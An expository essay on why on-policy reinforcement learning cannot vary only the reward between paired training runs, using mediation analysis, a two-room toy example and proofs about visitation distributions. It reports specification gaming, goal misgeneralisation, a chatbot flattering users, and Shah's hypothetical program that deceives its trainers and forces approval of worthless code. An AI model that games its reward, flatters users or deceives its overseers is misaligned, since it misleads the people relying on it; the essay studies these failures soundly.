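# Why on-policy reinforcement learning cannot vary only the reward between paired training runs

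## What paired training runs with different rewards are meant to show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Designers try to specify what they want through the reward function, the rule that assigns these rewards, but the trained agent may still do something they did not want. To find out whether the reward function caused this, researchers can train a second agent with a different reward function, keep everything else the same, and compare the two agents. Two such training runs are called paired runs.

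Whether paired training runs with different rewards form a controlled experiment depends on where the training data come from. In much of reinforcement learning, the agent produces its own data.

### How an agent learns, and from what data

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual formal model, the Markov decision process. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the agent can do. A transition rule $T(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, $d_0$ gives the probability of each starting state, and the reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the number the agent receives. In an arcade game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a button press, and the reward the points scored. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy.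 The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return.

One episode leaves behind a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions. Its probability under a policy is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

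The reward function does not appear in this formula, so it can change what the agent encounters only by changing the policy. Averaging over trajectories gives the visitation distribution, which is how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For example, a game-playing policy that always falls into the first pit visits only the screens before the pit, whatever reward lies beyond it.

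In on-policy learning, each update uses data that the current policy has just generated. The simplest version that Levine and colleagues describe works like this. The agent plays a batch of games with its present parameters $\theta_k$. For each action it adds up the discounted rewards that followed, then subtracts a baseline such as the average return, which leaves a positive number $\hat A$ if things went better than usual and a negative one if they went worse. The update

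$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha \sum \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\hat A(s,a)$$

makes the better-than-usual actions more probable, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the step. Then the agent plays a fresh batch with $\theta_{k+1}$, and so on.

Off-policy learning uses data from a policy other than the one in training. The game player might store all its old games in a replay buffer and keep learning from them long after its own play has changed. In offline learning, the program doesn't play at all and learns only from recordings, such as those of a thousand human games. The policy that generated the recordings is called the behaviour policy. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that offline learning is harder because, if nobody in the recordings tried a certain move, the learner cannot check its guess about that move by trying it.

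### The retraining test

When an agent misbehaves and its designers suspect the reward, they can run a retraining test. They write down the intended reward, which scores what they actually want, and train again from the start with the same network, algorithm, environment and amount of training. If the failure disappears, they blame the original reward, and if it persists, they blame how the agent generalised from its training. The test presupposes that these are two different ways training can go wrong.

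A reward can fail to capture what its designer wants. Researchers call this reward misspecification, and they call an agent's exploitation of it specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a robot that should stack a red block on a blue one. A full specification would require, among other things, that the top face of the red block be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these requirements. Without the first, the robot gets the same reward for placing the red block upside down. Human judgement can also be an imperfect proxy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often.

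Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), built nine flawed rewards across four environments. Some measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. For example, a traffic reward might give too much weight to commute time and too little to acceleration, which increases emissions. The researchers trained each agent on a flawed reward and scored it by the true one, which measures how badly the agent does by the standard its designers care about. To learn whether the true reward would have produced a better agent, researchers also have to train an agent on the true reward.

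An agent can also behave wrongly when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard demonstration, using the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimisation, a common on-policy method. Then they moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

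Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. By their definition it occurs when some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent now gets low reward because, while still acting capably, it appears to optimise a reward $R'$ different from the reward $R$ that it trained on. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective. (In CoinRun the training reward and the intended reward coincide, so the name does no harm; in the stacking example they would differ.)

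"Acting capably" needs a precise definition, since any string of button presses is optimal for some reward. The formal definition compares two probabilities for the observed trajectory. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, averages over agents that pursue various rewards, and the second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, averages over policies with no aim. Goal misgeneralisation requires low test reward together with $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, a path towards the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent distribution and 30 under the aimless one, so it counts as goal-directed. For a path that wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69, so it counts as a failure of capability. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence for CoinRun comes from behavioural experiments instead. One experiment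 made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to "move right" or "move to the wall", and the agent passed through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it.

Rohin Shah, who proposed the term goal misgeneralisation, uses it more broadly. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post he co-wrote, describes the core feature as a learned goal that correlated with the intended goal in training but diverges from it in some later situation. This account does not require reinforcement learning. It also does not require a sharp line between training and testing, because whenever a system acts, everything before that moment can be treated as its training.

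The CoinRun and stacking robot examples suggest that the two failures can be told apart without retraining, by scoring the misbehaviour with the training reward. The robot that turns the block upside down scores well, while the agent that runs past the coin scores badly. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the failures in this way.

In the robot case, retraining with a repaired reward should remove the failure, since an upside-down block would no longer earn reward. In CoinRun, the reward is already the intended one, so there is nothing to repair, and the behaviour recurred across random seeds. When Langosco and colleagues kept the reward function the same but placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. This is good evidence that the original levels left the agent free to learn the wrong goal.

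Suppose the designers had instead carelessly written a reward of 10 points for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the original training levels, the agent would receive this reward exactly when it would receive the coin reward. Given the same random numbers, the paired runs would therefore be identical at every step. The failure would remain, and it would count as a failure of generalisation under the retraining test, even though the reward was plainly a bad statement of what the designers wanted. If the coin were displaced in 2% of the levels, the two rewards would sometimes differ, and the test might give the opposite result. The test therefore shows only whether the flaw in a reward made a difference to an agent trained in a particular environment, not whether the reward is well written in general.

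### Sorting failures by their cause

Shah thinks that many failures do not fit cleanly into either goal misgeneralisation or specification gaming. He and his co-authors discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which would advise a user on how to rob a grocery store. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) reports the conjecture that such answers came from goal misgeneralisation and not from a misspecified reward. However, the people who scored answers during training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have scored these answers highly. Shah and his co-authors asked the InstructGPT researchers, who guessed that some labellers would have given high scores and others low ones. The failure is goal misgeneralisation if the labellers would have preferred a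 polite refusal, and specification gaming if they would not. Shah and his co-authors expect such questions to get harder as systems grow more complicated.

Shah's objection applies to any scheme that compares the agent's behaviour with "the reward" in a new situation, because someone has to specify what the reward would have been there. This is easy when the reward is a few lines of code, as in CoinRun. When the reward comes from human judgement, somebody has to choose a counterfactual, and that choice determines the classification. It is also odd for the classification to depend on a reward that nobody ever gave, since that reward had no influence on the agent. One could ask instead whether the feedback during actual training was bad, but then "bad" needs a definition that settles, for example, whether a good answer deserves reward if the system produced it for a bad reason.

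In an informal quiz of more than ten alignment researchers, Shah described a program that wrote useful code in training and, once deployed, forced people to approve worthless code. Most of them blamed the training objective. When a second version added that the program had been deceiving its trainers from the start, almost all blamed the agent's own goals. The second story only adds detail to the first, so at least one of the answers was too confident. Shah accepts that CoinRun is a clear case of goal misgeneralisation. His complaint is about mixed cases, which may well be the common ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) points out that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalise badly as well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a later paper by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, traces misalignment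 to incorrect training inputs and to flawed cognition in the model, and warns that the two may not be clearly separable. It lists both as causes when a chatbot flatters its users: raters favoured answers that matched their own views, and some part of the model infers what the user wants to hear.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had already proposed a way around the counterfactual in his 2022 post *Outer vs inner misalignment*. He argues that when a policy misbehaves after training, we care about what caused the misbehaviour. Nobody trains the policy further in the new situation, so the reward it would have received there cannot be the cause. The possible causes are the rewards it received during training and its inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of the network and the learning algorithm to favour one solution over others that fit the training equally well. Ngo calls a failure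 "outer" if incorrect training rewards were the primary cause and "inner" if inductive biases were.

Ngo admits that this is rough, since both contribute to everything a policy does. He suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few rewards would have been enough, the failure is clearly outer. If the biases were so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have helped, it is clearly inner. Shah is still unpersuaded by talk of a root cause, because often there isn't a single one. That seems right, but it is a bigger problem for Ngo's labels than for his measure, since the amount of change needed can fall between the two extremes.

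Put this way, the question is about a training run that did not happen, and researchers can often carry that run out. They can train the second agent and watch it instead of guessing what a labeller would have said about a situation that never came up. This retraining test is cruder than Ngo's measure. It tries only one alternative reward, so a failure that persists under the intended reward might still have disappeared under another. If the failure becomes half as frequent, the result suggests that the original reward was partly to blame but doesn't settle the question.

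The more serious difficulty is that changing the reward also changes the data the agent learns from. In supervised learning, a program learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, so an experimenter can relabel a collection of photographs without changing the photographs. An on-policy agent learns from games played by its current policy. A different reward leads to a different update, and the updated policy plays the next batch of games, so the second agent begins to learn from experiences that the first never had. Langosco and colleagues themselves note that updating the policy in online reinforcement learning shifts the training distribution.

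If the failure disappears in the second run, the new reward may have taught the agent something different about the same situations, or it may have led the agent into different situations. Comparing the finished agents gives the total effect of the reward, which includes both. But a person who blames "the reward" may mean only the fixed-data effect, the difference that would remain if both agents learned from the same data. The total effect and the fixed-data effect could differ greatly. In CoinRun, different experience in 2% of the levels was enough to change which goal the agent learned, even though the reward function stayed the same.

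## Choosing which effect of the reward to measure

The total effect of a changed reward and its fixed-data effect are different quantities, so anyone comparing paired runs has to decide which one to measure, preferably before training starts. Social scientists face a similar choice when they study why a treatment works. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* attributes most of the confusion in their studies to researchers fitting a statistical model before defining the causal quantity they want.

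### Two routes from the reward to the agent

In a causal graph, each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For a single update of an on-policy agent, one arrow runs from the reward to the new policy, because the reward determines which actions the update reinforces. Another runs from the data to the new policy, because the update can only reinforce actions the agent took in states it reached. "Data" here means the record of states and actions, without the rewards. If it included the rewards, changing the reward would change the data by definition, and no experiment could vary the reward while holding the data fixed.

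The untrained policy gathers the first batch of data. The reward has not yet influenced that policy, so paired runs with the same random numbers begin with identical data. From the second batch onwards the data may differ, because the reward has by then shaped the policy that gathers them. The reward therefore also affects the finished agent through the data, and each further update adds to this effect. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) attribute this coupling between learning and data generation to reinforcement learning agents' control over their own future data. They show that the coupling can hold an agent on a series of plateaus, where it learns one thing at a time even though learning several in parallel would be better.

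The new data are not a confounder, because they are an effect of the new reward. A confounder is, roughly, something that influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare afterwards. If a laboratory ran its new reward on newer machines with larger batches, batch size would be a confounder, since it goes along with the choice of reward and may affect the result by itself. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) compare six candidate definitions, all of which begin with a variable that precedes the treatment. They add that, in a causal graph, the requirement could instead be that the variable is not an effect of the treatment.

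The data from the second batch onwards fail both requirements because they come after the experimenter has chosen the reward and are an effect of that choice. This makes them a mediator, which *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2019) defines as a variable on a causal pathway from the treatment to the outcome.

The distinction matters because a confounder biases a comparison, whereas a mediator is part of how the treatment works. In paired runs, the experimenter sets the reward, and nothing the agent later experiences can influence that choice. If the runs match in everything that precedes the reward, and there are enough of them to average out chance, the difference between the trained agents is a valid measurement of the total effect. Correcting it for differences in the data is unnecessary and would remove part of that effect. It is an error, however, to report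 the total effect as if it were the fixed-data effect.

### Definitions

Statisticians' notation makes the difference exact. Let $D(r)$ be the data that a training run generates when its reward is $r$. Suppose an agent learns with reward $r$ from data $d$, and let $Y(r,d)$ be some measure of its behaviour after training, such as how often it misbehaves in a fixed test. An ordinary run gives $Y(r,D(r))$, while $Y(r,D(r'))$ is the behaviour of an agent that learns with reward $r$ from the data that a run with reward $r'$ generated. These quantities are called potential outcomes because each is what would happen under given conditions, even if those conditions never occur.

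Now let $r$ be the original reward and $r'$ its replacement, and let $\mathbb{E}$ average over random seeds, which fix the agent's starting weights and the chance events of training. Four effects matter:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(r',D(r')) - Y(r,D(r))\,]\\
\text{controlled direct effect at } d &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(r',d) - Y(r,d)\,]\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(r',D(r)) - Y(r,D(r))\,]\\
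\text{natural indirect effect} &= \mathbb{E}[\,Y(r,D(r')) - Y(r,D(r))\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The controlled and natural direct effects both hold the data fixed. For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter picks the dataset $d$, and there is a separate effect for each $d$. For the natural direct effect, both learners get the data that the original reward produced. The natural indirect effect is the reward's effect through the data. The learner keeps the original reward but gets the data that the new reward would have produced.

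James Robins and Sander Greenland described the natural direct effect in 1992, calling it the "pure direct effect". Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, explain it with a trial in which smokers quit, have fewer heart attacks, and develop high blood pressure less often. Researchers would like to know what fraction of the benefit has nothing to do with blood pressure. Every definition of a direct effect concerns whether the outcome would differ if the treatment changed and the mediator, here blood pressure, "remained unchanged", but the definitions differ on what "unchanged" means.

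The choice of which effect to measure can matter a good deal. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a patient who takes aspirin only if he gets a certain drug, because the drug gives him headaches. The drug works on him only in combination with aspirin. Its natural direct effect on him is zero, because without the drug he takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive. Reward comparisons can have the same structure. Suppose an agent opens a certain door only if it is rewarded for doing so. The reward $r$ gives nothing for opening the door or for breaking the vase behind it, and $r'$ rewards both. Under $r'$ the agent learns to break the vase. A learner given the data from $r$ with the reward $r'$ never finds the vase, so it is never rewarded for breaking it. A learner given the data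 from $r'$ with the reward $r$ finds the vase but gets nothing for breaking it. Neither learns to break the vase, so the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are both zero, although the total effect is as large as it could be.

So the two natural effects need not add up to the total. The equation that always holds, one of a pair that Pearl proves, is

$$\text{TE}(r\to r') = \text{NDE}(r\to r') - \text{NIE}(r'\to r),$$

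where the last term is the indirect effect of switching back from the new reward to the old one. In linear models, switching back simply undoes the switch, and direct and indirect effects sum to the total. Training a neural network is not linear. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give two ways to split a total effect, depending on whether one changes the treatment first or the mediator first. For the vase, changing the reward first and then the data credits the whole effect to the data, and the opposite order credits all of it to the reward. A statement such as "60% of the effect came from the data" therefore means little unless it comes with the order of the two steps.

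In medicine, measuring the natural direct effect of a drug also requires observing the same patient twice. Researchers would have to see how much aspirin the patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug with exactly that much aspirin. After the first half of this experiment, the patient is usually no longer suitable for the second. Robins and Greenland pointed out that randomising two separate groups doesn't help. In reinforcement learning, a computer can store everything the first agent did, start a second agent from the same initial weights, and train it on that record with a different reward. Experiments can therefore measure natural effects in reinforcement learning to a degree seldom possible in people.

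Measuring the natural direct effect requires two agents. Within a single run, the policy after the first update is the starting point for the second update and also gathers the second batch of data. To isolate this effect, the starting point would have to be the policy that $r'$ produced, while the data would have to come from the policy that $r$ produced. Statisticians call a variable that must take two different values in this way a recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that, in most settings, average natural effects cannot be worked out from data when there is such a variable. Two agents avoid the contradiction because one can gather data under $r$ while the other learns under $r'$. The crossed design does this in both directions by training with each of the two rewards on data generated under each reward.

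Robins and colleagues similarly recommend splitting a treatment given to people, rather than imagining an intervention on the mediator. For example, a trial could give people nicotine-free cigarettes to find the part of smoking's harm that doesn't come from nicotine. Other treatments are harder to split. In knee surgery, the quality of the artificial knee and the skill of the surgeon are separate components, but *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that both probably affect how fast the patient walks, so neither isolates the benefit that bypasses walking speed. A reward function is easier to split, because a programmer can use one reward to train the agent that gathers the data and another to train the agent under study.

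The meaning of $Y(r',D(r))$ depends on how the learner uses data from another policy. The formula for an on-policy update assumes that the current policy chose the actions, so the experimenter has to specify what the learner does with other data, and different choices may produce different trained agents. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only once it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention. In paired runs, a fixed-data effect is therefore always specific to one way of learning from another policy's data, and it may differ slightly from the same reward's effect in the original on-policy algorithm.

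### Two rewards that agree about a room

A small invented example shows how much the effects can differ. Its figures come from solving two equations.

An agent begins each episode by going left or right. If it goes left, it receives $c$ and the episode ends. If it goes right, it enters a room where it receives 1 for acting honestly or 0 for taking a shortcut. Reward A sets $c=0$, and reward B sets $c=2$. The two rewards are identical in the right-hand room.

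The policy has two adjustable numbers, $a$ and $b$. The agent goes right with probability $p=\text{sigmoid}(a)$ and, once there, acts honestly with probability $h=\text{sigmoid}(b)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both numbers start at 0, so the agent begins by choosing at random. Its expected pay is $(1-p)c+ph$. If training consists of very many tiny steps, each in the direction that raises expected pay fastest, the numbers change at the rates

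$$\frac{da}{dt}=p(1-p)(h-c), \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=p\,h(1-h).$$

The reward for going left, $c$, appears only in the equation for $a$, so at the start honesty improves at the same rate under A and B. But the equation for $b$ contains the factor $p$, because the agent can practise honesty only when it goes right. Under A, the agent earns reward only by going right, so $p$ rises towards 1. Under B, going left earns 2 and going right earns at most 1, so $p$ falls towards 0 and the agent practises honesty less and less.

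Suppose a tester places each agent in the right-hand room at $t\approx115$. The agent trained on A takes the shortcut about 1% of the time, and the agent trained on B takes it about 27% of the time, even though nothing in reward B favours the shortcut. Training for ten times as long lowers these rates to about 0.1% and 21%, so longer training does little to correct the second agent's behaviour.

One can check that the data carry the whole difference. Let $N$ be the total time spent in the right-hand room, the integral of $p$ over training. Dividing the equation for $b$ by $p$ gives $db/dN=h(1-h)$, and solving this gives

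$$e^b+2b-e^{-b}=N.$$

The reward does not appear in this formula, so honesty depends only on practice. By $t\approx115$, the agent trained on A has had about 108 units of practice and the agent trained on B about 4. A learner that used reward B on the visits recorded under A would end up taking the shortcut 1% of the time, and a learner that used reward A on the visits recorded under B would take it 27% of the time. The problem with borrowed data does not affect this result, because learners with equal practice behave identically in the room. For this test, switching from A to B therefore has a total effect of 26 percentage points, with a natural direct effect of zero and a natural indirect effect of 26 points.

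These results depend on what the tester measures. If the agents run as trained, without being placed in the room, the total effect changes sign: the shortcut turns up in about 1% of episodes under A and 0.2% under B, because the second agent hardly ever goes right. The definition of $Y$, the measured behaviour, should therefore specify where the test begins as well as what counts as misbehaviour. If $Y$ is the choice between left and right, the two rewards have a direct effect, since they give different amounts for going left.

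The example unrealistically gives each choice its own parameter, so learning to go left does not affect honesty. In a neural network, the same weights serve both choices, so a reward for going left could change behaviour in the right-hand room even if the data stayed the same. The direct effect would then probably not be exactly zero.

The example also shows why one update is not a safe guide to the whole of training. At the first step the rewards have the same effect on honesty, and the gap opens only as earlier changes alter later experience. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a comparable pattern in a study of medical interns who received encouraging messages on their phones. The messages' immediate effects on mood, whether direct or through exercise and sleep, were statistically insignificant. The delayed effects,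 which worked through the interns' later condition, were significant and made up most of the total. The study is only an analogy, because its treatment was a rule for sending messages rather than a training reward, but in both cases earlier changes repeatedly affect what happens later.

### Matching the claim to the effect

Suppose the designers meant to train on reward A, trained on B by mistake, and then discovered the shortcut. To learn whether A would have prevented it, they need the total effect. The retraining test measures this effect directly and shows that A would have prevented the shortcut almost entirely.

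A good result in the retraining test doesn't show whether the agent learned a behaviour because that behaviour was rewarded. In the example, the agent did not, as we can tell from reward B, which gives nothing for the shortcut. But reading the reward is not enough in general. A reward may cover something the agent never encountered in training, in which case that part of the reward taught it nothing. When the reward comes from human judgements, there is no formula to read. An experimenter who wants evidence needs to hold fixed a set of data that includes the behaviour and see whether changing the reward still makes a difference. Even then, a difference doesn't quite prove that the behaviour itself was rewarded. It might arise because an alternative went unrewarded, or because something similar was rewarded elsewhere.

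American courts have made the same distinction in discrimination cases. In a ruling Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". If race affects an applicant's chances through qualifications, that contributes to the total effect but does not show that the employer discriminated.

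If a team plans to train on an existing archive and wants to know whether a new reward is safe to use with it, the team needs the controlled direct effect at that dataset. On-policy runs may mislead the team badly, because each would gather data that the archive lacks. If a team wants to know whether its old reward would have led to the same problem with the data the agent gathered under the new reward, it needs the natural indirect effect.

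Selecting only the paired runs in which both agents happened to generate the same data is unlikely to give a useful direct effect. This approach resembles the principal stratum direct effect in statistics, which considers only people whose mediator would be the same under either treatment. Richardson and Rotnitzky list its drawbacks, including that it is undefined when the treatment changes the mediator for everybody. This is likely to be the normal case in long training runs. If two rewards ever score the agent's experience differently in a way that affects an update, the policies diverge, and the data are unlikely to stay identical for the rest of training. If the rewards never do this, the two runs are identical and the effect is zero.

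### Is the total effect all that matters?

One might object that only the total effect is worth measuring, because developers deploy the agent that training produced, with whatever experience it gathered. Users won't encounter an agent that learned with one reward from data collected under another, and people affected by an agent's misbehavior don't care whether the reward caused it directly or through the data the agent collected.

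For some decisions, the total effect is the right quantity to measure. A developer who has to choose between two rewards, and will train with exactly the set-up used in the comparison, needs only the total effect. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* takes a similar position in medical statistics. It accepts that the total effect may be enough when the treatment doesn't work through an intermediate event, or when that mechanism creates no ambiguity, and suggests looking at other quantities when the mechanism does create ambiguity.

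The objection fails once somebody has to repair the agent, because the right repair depends on the route by which the reward led to the shortcut. Compare B with a third reward, C, which gives 1 for the shortcut and 0 for everything else. After training on C, the agent takes the shortcut about 99% of the time. Retraining on A fixes both the agent trained on B and the agent trained on C, and in both cases the designers would conclude that the reward was at fault. But the agent trained on B can also be fixed without changing the reward. If half of all episodes begin in the right-hand room, the agent takes the shortcut only about 2% of the time after the same amount of training on B. Under C, starting more episodes there would give the agent more practice at the shortcut, so the only fix is to correct the reward.

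Going left may really be worth 2, in which case B is an accurate statement of what the designers want. If they see only that A makes the shortcut disappear, they could easily switch to A and get an agent that behaves honestly in the right-hand room but spends nearly all its time there, when it should be going left. They needed more varied data instead, such as the few CoinRun levels in which the coin was moved.

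Pearl makes the same argument about the drug that causes headaches. The total effect measures how much the drug helps people who take aspirin as they now do. A manufacturer thinking of removing the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work without it, which is a question about the natural direct effect. The reply to the practical reader rests on this analogy and on the arithmetic of the rooms, but neither shows how often the two remedies give different results in large training runs, which is an empirical question.

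The total effect also depends on the training set-up. If half the episodes start in the right-hand room under both rewards, the difference between A and B shrinks from 26 percentage points to about 1. A developer who had recorded "reward B causes shortcuts" as a fact about the reward would then be wrong about a project with those starting positions. Pearl describes a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents some by preventing pregnancies, which can cause clots too. The pill's total effect varies with how likely the women are to become pregnant, while its direct effect is a more stable biological fact that carries over from one population to another. A fixed-data effect does not always carry over, because it can vary with the dataset, as the vase behind the door shows. But because the dataset is named, a later reader can check whether the conditions still hold.

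## How two on-policy runs come to differ in their data

Two on-policy runs that start from the same weights and use the same random numbers collect the same first batch of data, but they may have no data in common after that. The update formula shows how the difference begins.

### Where the reward and the visits enter an update

Let $J_r(\theta)$ be the expected return, under reward $r$, of the policy with parameters $\theta$. An on-policy update estimates the direction in which $J_r$ rises fastest and takes a step that way. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this direction is

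$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\theta)=\sum_s \mu_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_r^{\pi}(s,a),$$

a result now called the policy gradient theorem. Here $\mu_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ in an episode, with later visits discounted, and $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on.

The reward function appears only inside $Q$, while the visits appear both as the weights $\mu$ and inside $Q$, because the return from an action depends on where the policy goes next. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) works through the case where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. The derivative with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is then the product $\mu_\pi(s)\,Q_r^\pi(s,a)$, so a state that the policy never reaches contributes nothing, however much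 reward is available there. A small update can therefore mean that the policy is already good, or only that it rarely visits the states where it is bad.

The formula contains no derivative of $\mu$, which, as Sutton and colleagues point out, lets an agent estimate the gradient from its own samples without working out how a change in policy would alter the states it reaches. The visits still change when the policy does, and the next gradient uses the new policy's visits as weights.

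### Splitting the gap between two runs

Let $\theta_k$ be the parameters after $k$ updates with reward $r$, and $D_k$ the batch that the agent then collects. Let $\theta'_k$ and $D'_k$ be the same things in the run with reward $r'$. Write $G_r(\theta,D)$ for the change that one update makes to the parameters $\theta$ when the batch is $D$ and the reward is $r$. If $\delta_k=\theta'_k-\theta_k$ is the gap between the runs, then

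$$\delta_{k+1}=\delta_k+\big[G_{r'}(\theta_k,D_k)-G_r(\theta_k,D_k)\big]+\big[G_{r'}(\theta'_k,D'_k)-G_{r'}(\theta_k,D_k)\big].$$

This is only bookkeeping, since the same quantity is added and subtracted. But each part has a meaning. The gap after update $k+1$ is the gap that already existed, plus the difference that the reward makes to one learner on one batch, plus the difference that comes from the second run's having other parameters and other data. (For the equation to be exact, $\theta$ has to include everything that the program carries from one update to the next, such as the optimiser's running averages and any learned value estimates.)

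At the first update, the set-up guarantees that the runs have the same parameters and the same batch, so the last bracket is zero and the reward accounts for the whole gap. After that, the bracket stays zero only while both rewards happen to produce exactly the same updates.

The two-room example shows the brackets at work. Recall that the parameter $a$ governs the choice between left and right, $b$ governs honesty in the right-hand room, and the rewards A and B differ only in what they pay for going left. Take steps of size 1 and use exact gradients in place of sampled batches. After one update $b$ is 0.125 in both runs, but the probability of going right is 0.53 under A and 0.41 under B. The second update multiplies the incentive to be honest by that probability, which takes $b$ to 0.257 under A and 0.226 under B. The gap, as the value under B minus the value under A, splits like this:

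| | $a$ (going right) | $b$ (honesty) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after the first update | −0.500 | 0 |
| Reward, on A's parameters and data | −0.498 | 0 |
| Different parameters and data | +0.011 | −0.031 |
| Gap after the second update | −0.987 | −0.031 |

For $a$, nearly all of the gap comes directly from the reward. For $b$, the reward contributes nothing directly at either update, and would contribute nothing directly at any later one, yet the runs have begun to differ in honesty.

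Summing the middle bracket over a whole run does not give the fixed-data effect, because each term starts from the parameters of the run with reward $r$, not those of a second learner trained on the same data with $r'$.

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive an approximate recursion for how removing one training sample would change an agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One term, the optimisation effect, covers how different parameters respond to the same data, and the other, the sampling effect, covers the change in the data. They tested the recursion on two simulated walking tasks by removing sets of samples and retraining, with fresh data for the later round. Including the sampling term changed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.191 to 0.192 on one task and left it at 0.218 on the other.

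This is only thin evidence that the effect through the data is usually negligible. The test covered two rounds of training, which leaves little time for a change in the data to build up. Correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the actual effects unexplained, so the sampling term may have added little because the approximation captures it badly. A new reward can change the scores of many samples in every batch, whereas Liu and colleagues perturb a single round. They call it an open question when sampling effects dominate. In the two-room example, the entire effect on honesty comes through sampling.

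### Why different behaviour implies different data

A short proof shows that, except in some edge cases, no two rewards in on-policy learning can produce different behaviour while the data stay the same.

Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)=\mu_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ be the visitation distribution, and suppose that two policies in the same environment have $\rho_\pi=\rho_{\pi'}$. The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so adding up $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions gives $\mu_\pi(s)$. The two policies therefore also visit each state equally often. In any state with $\mu_\pi(s)>0$ we can divide:

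$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_\pi(s)}=\frac{\rho_{\pi'}(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi'}(s)}=\pi'(a\mid s).$$

So the policies agree in every state they visit. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves the same theorem for programs that learn by copying an expert. In that setting, a complete enough record of the expert's visits determines the expert's policy in every state on the record.

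The theorem implies that if two policies behave differently in any state that either of them reaches, they generate different data. In paired runs, a new reward therefore either leaves behaviour on the training distribution unchanged or leads the agents to produce different data for their next update. This holds for any choice of seeds, batch size or learning rate.

Two runs of a single update are an exception. They can learn different behaviour from an identical batch, because the last policy of a run generates no training data. In a longer run, the training data would be unaffected only if the whole behavioural difference arose in the final update.

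The actions in $\rho$ are essential. Bergerault and colleagues construct a three-state game in which two policies visit every state equally often, yet one earns an average of 2/3 per step and the other loses an average of 1, because different moves can connect the same states. An experimenter who logs only the states could miss a difference this large.

The proof also assumes that a policy chooses its action from the current state alone. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) notes that policies with memory can have the same visitation distribution and still produce different trajectories. Counting whatever the agent remembers as part of the state solves this. If the policy depends on the time step, one can divide separately for each step, as *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) does for fixed-length episodes.

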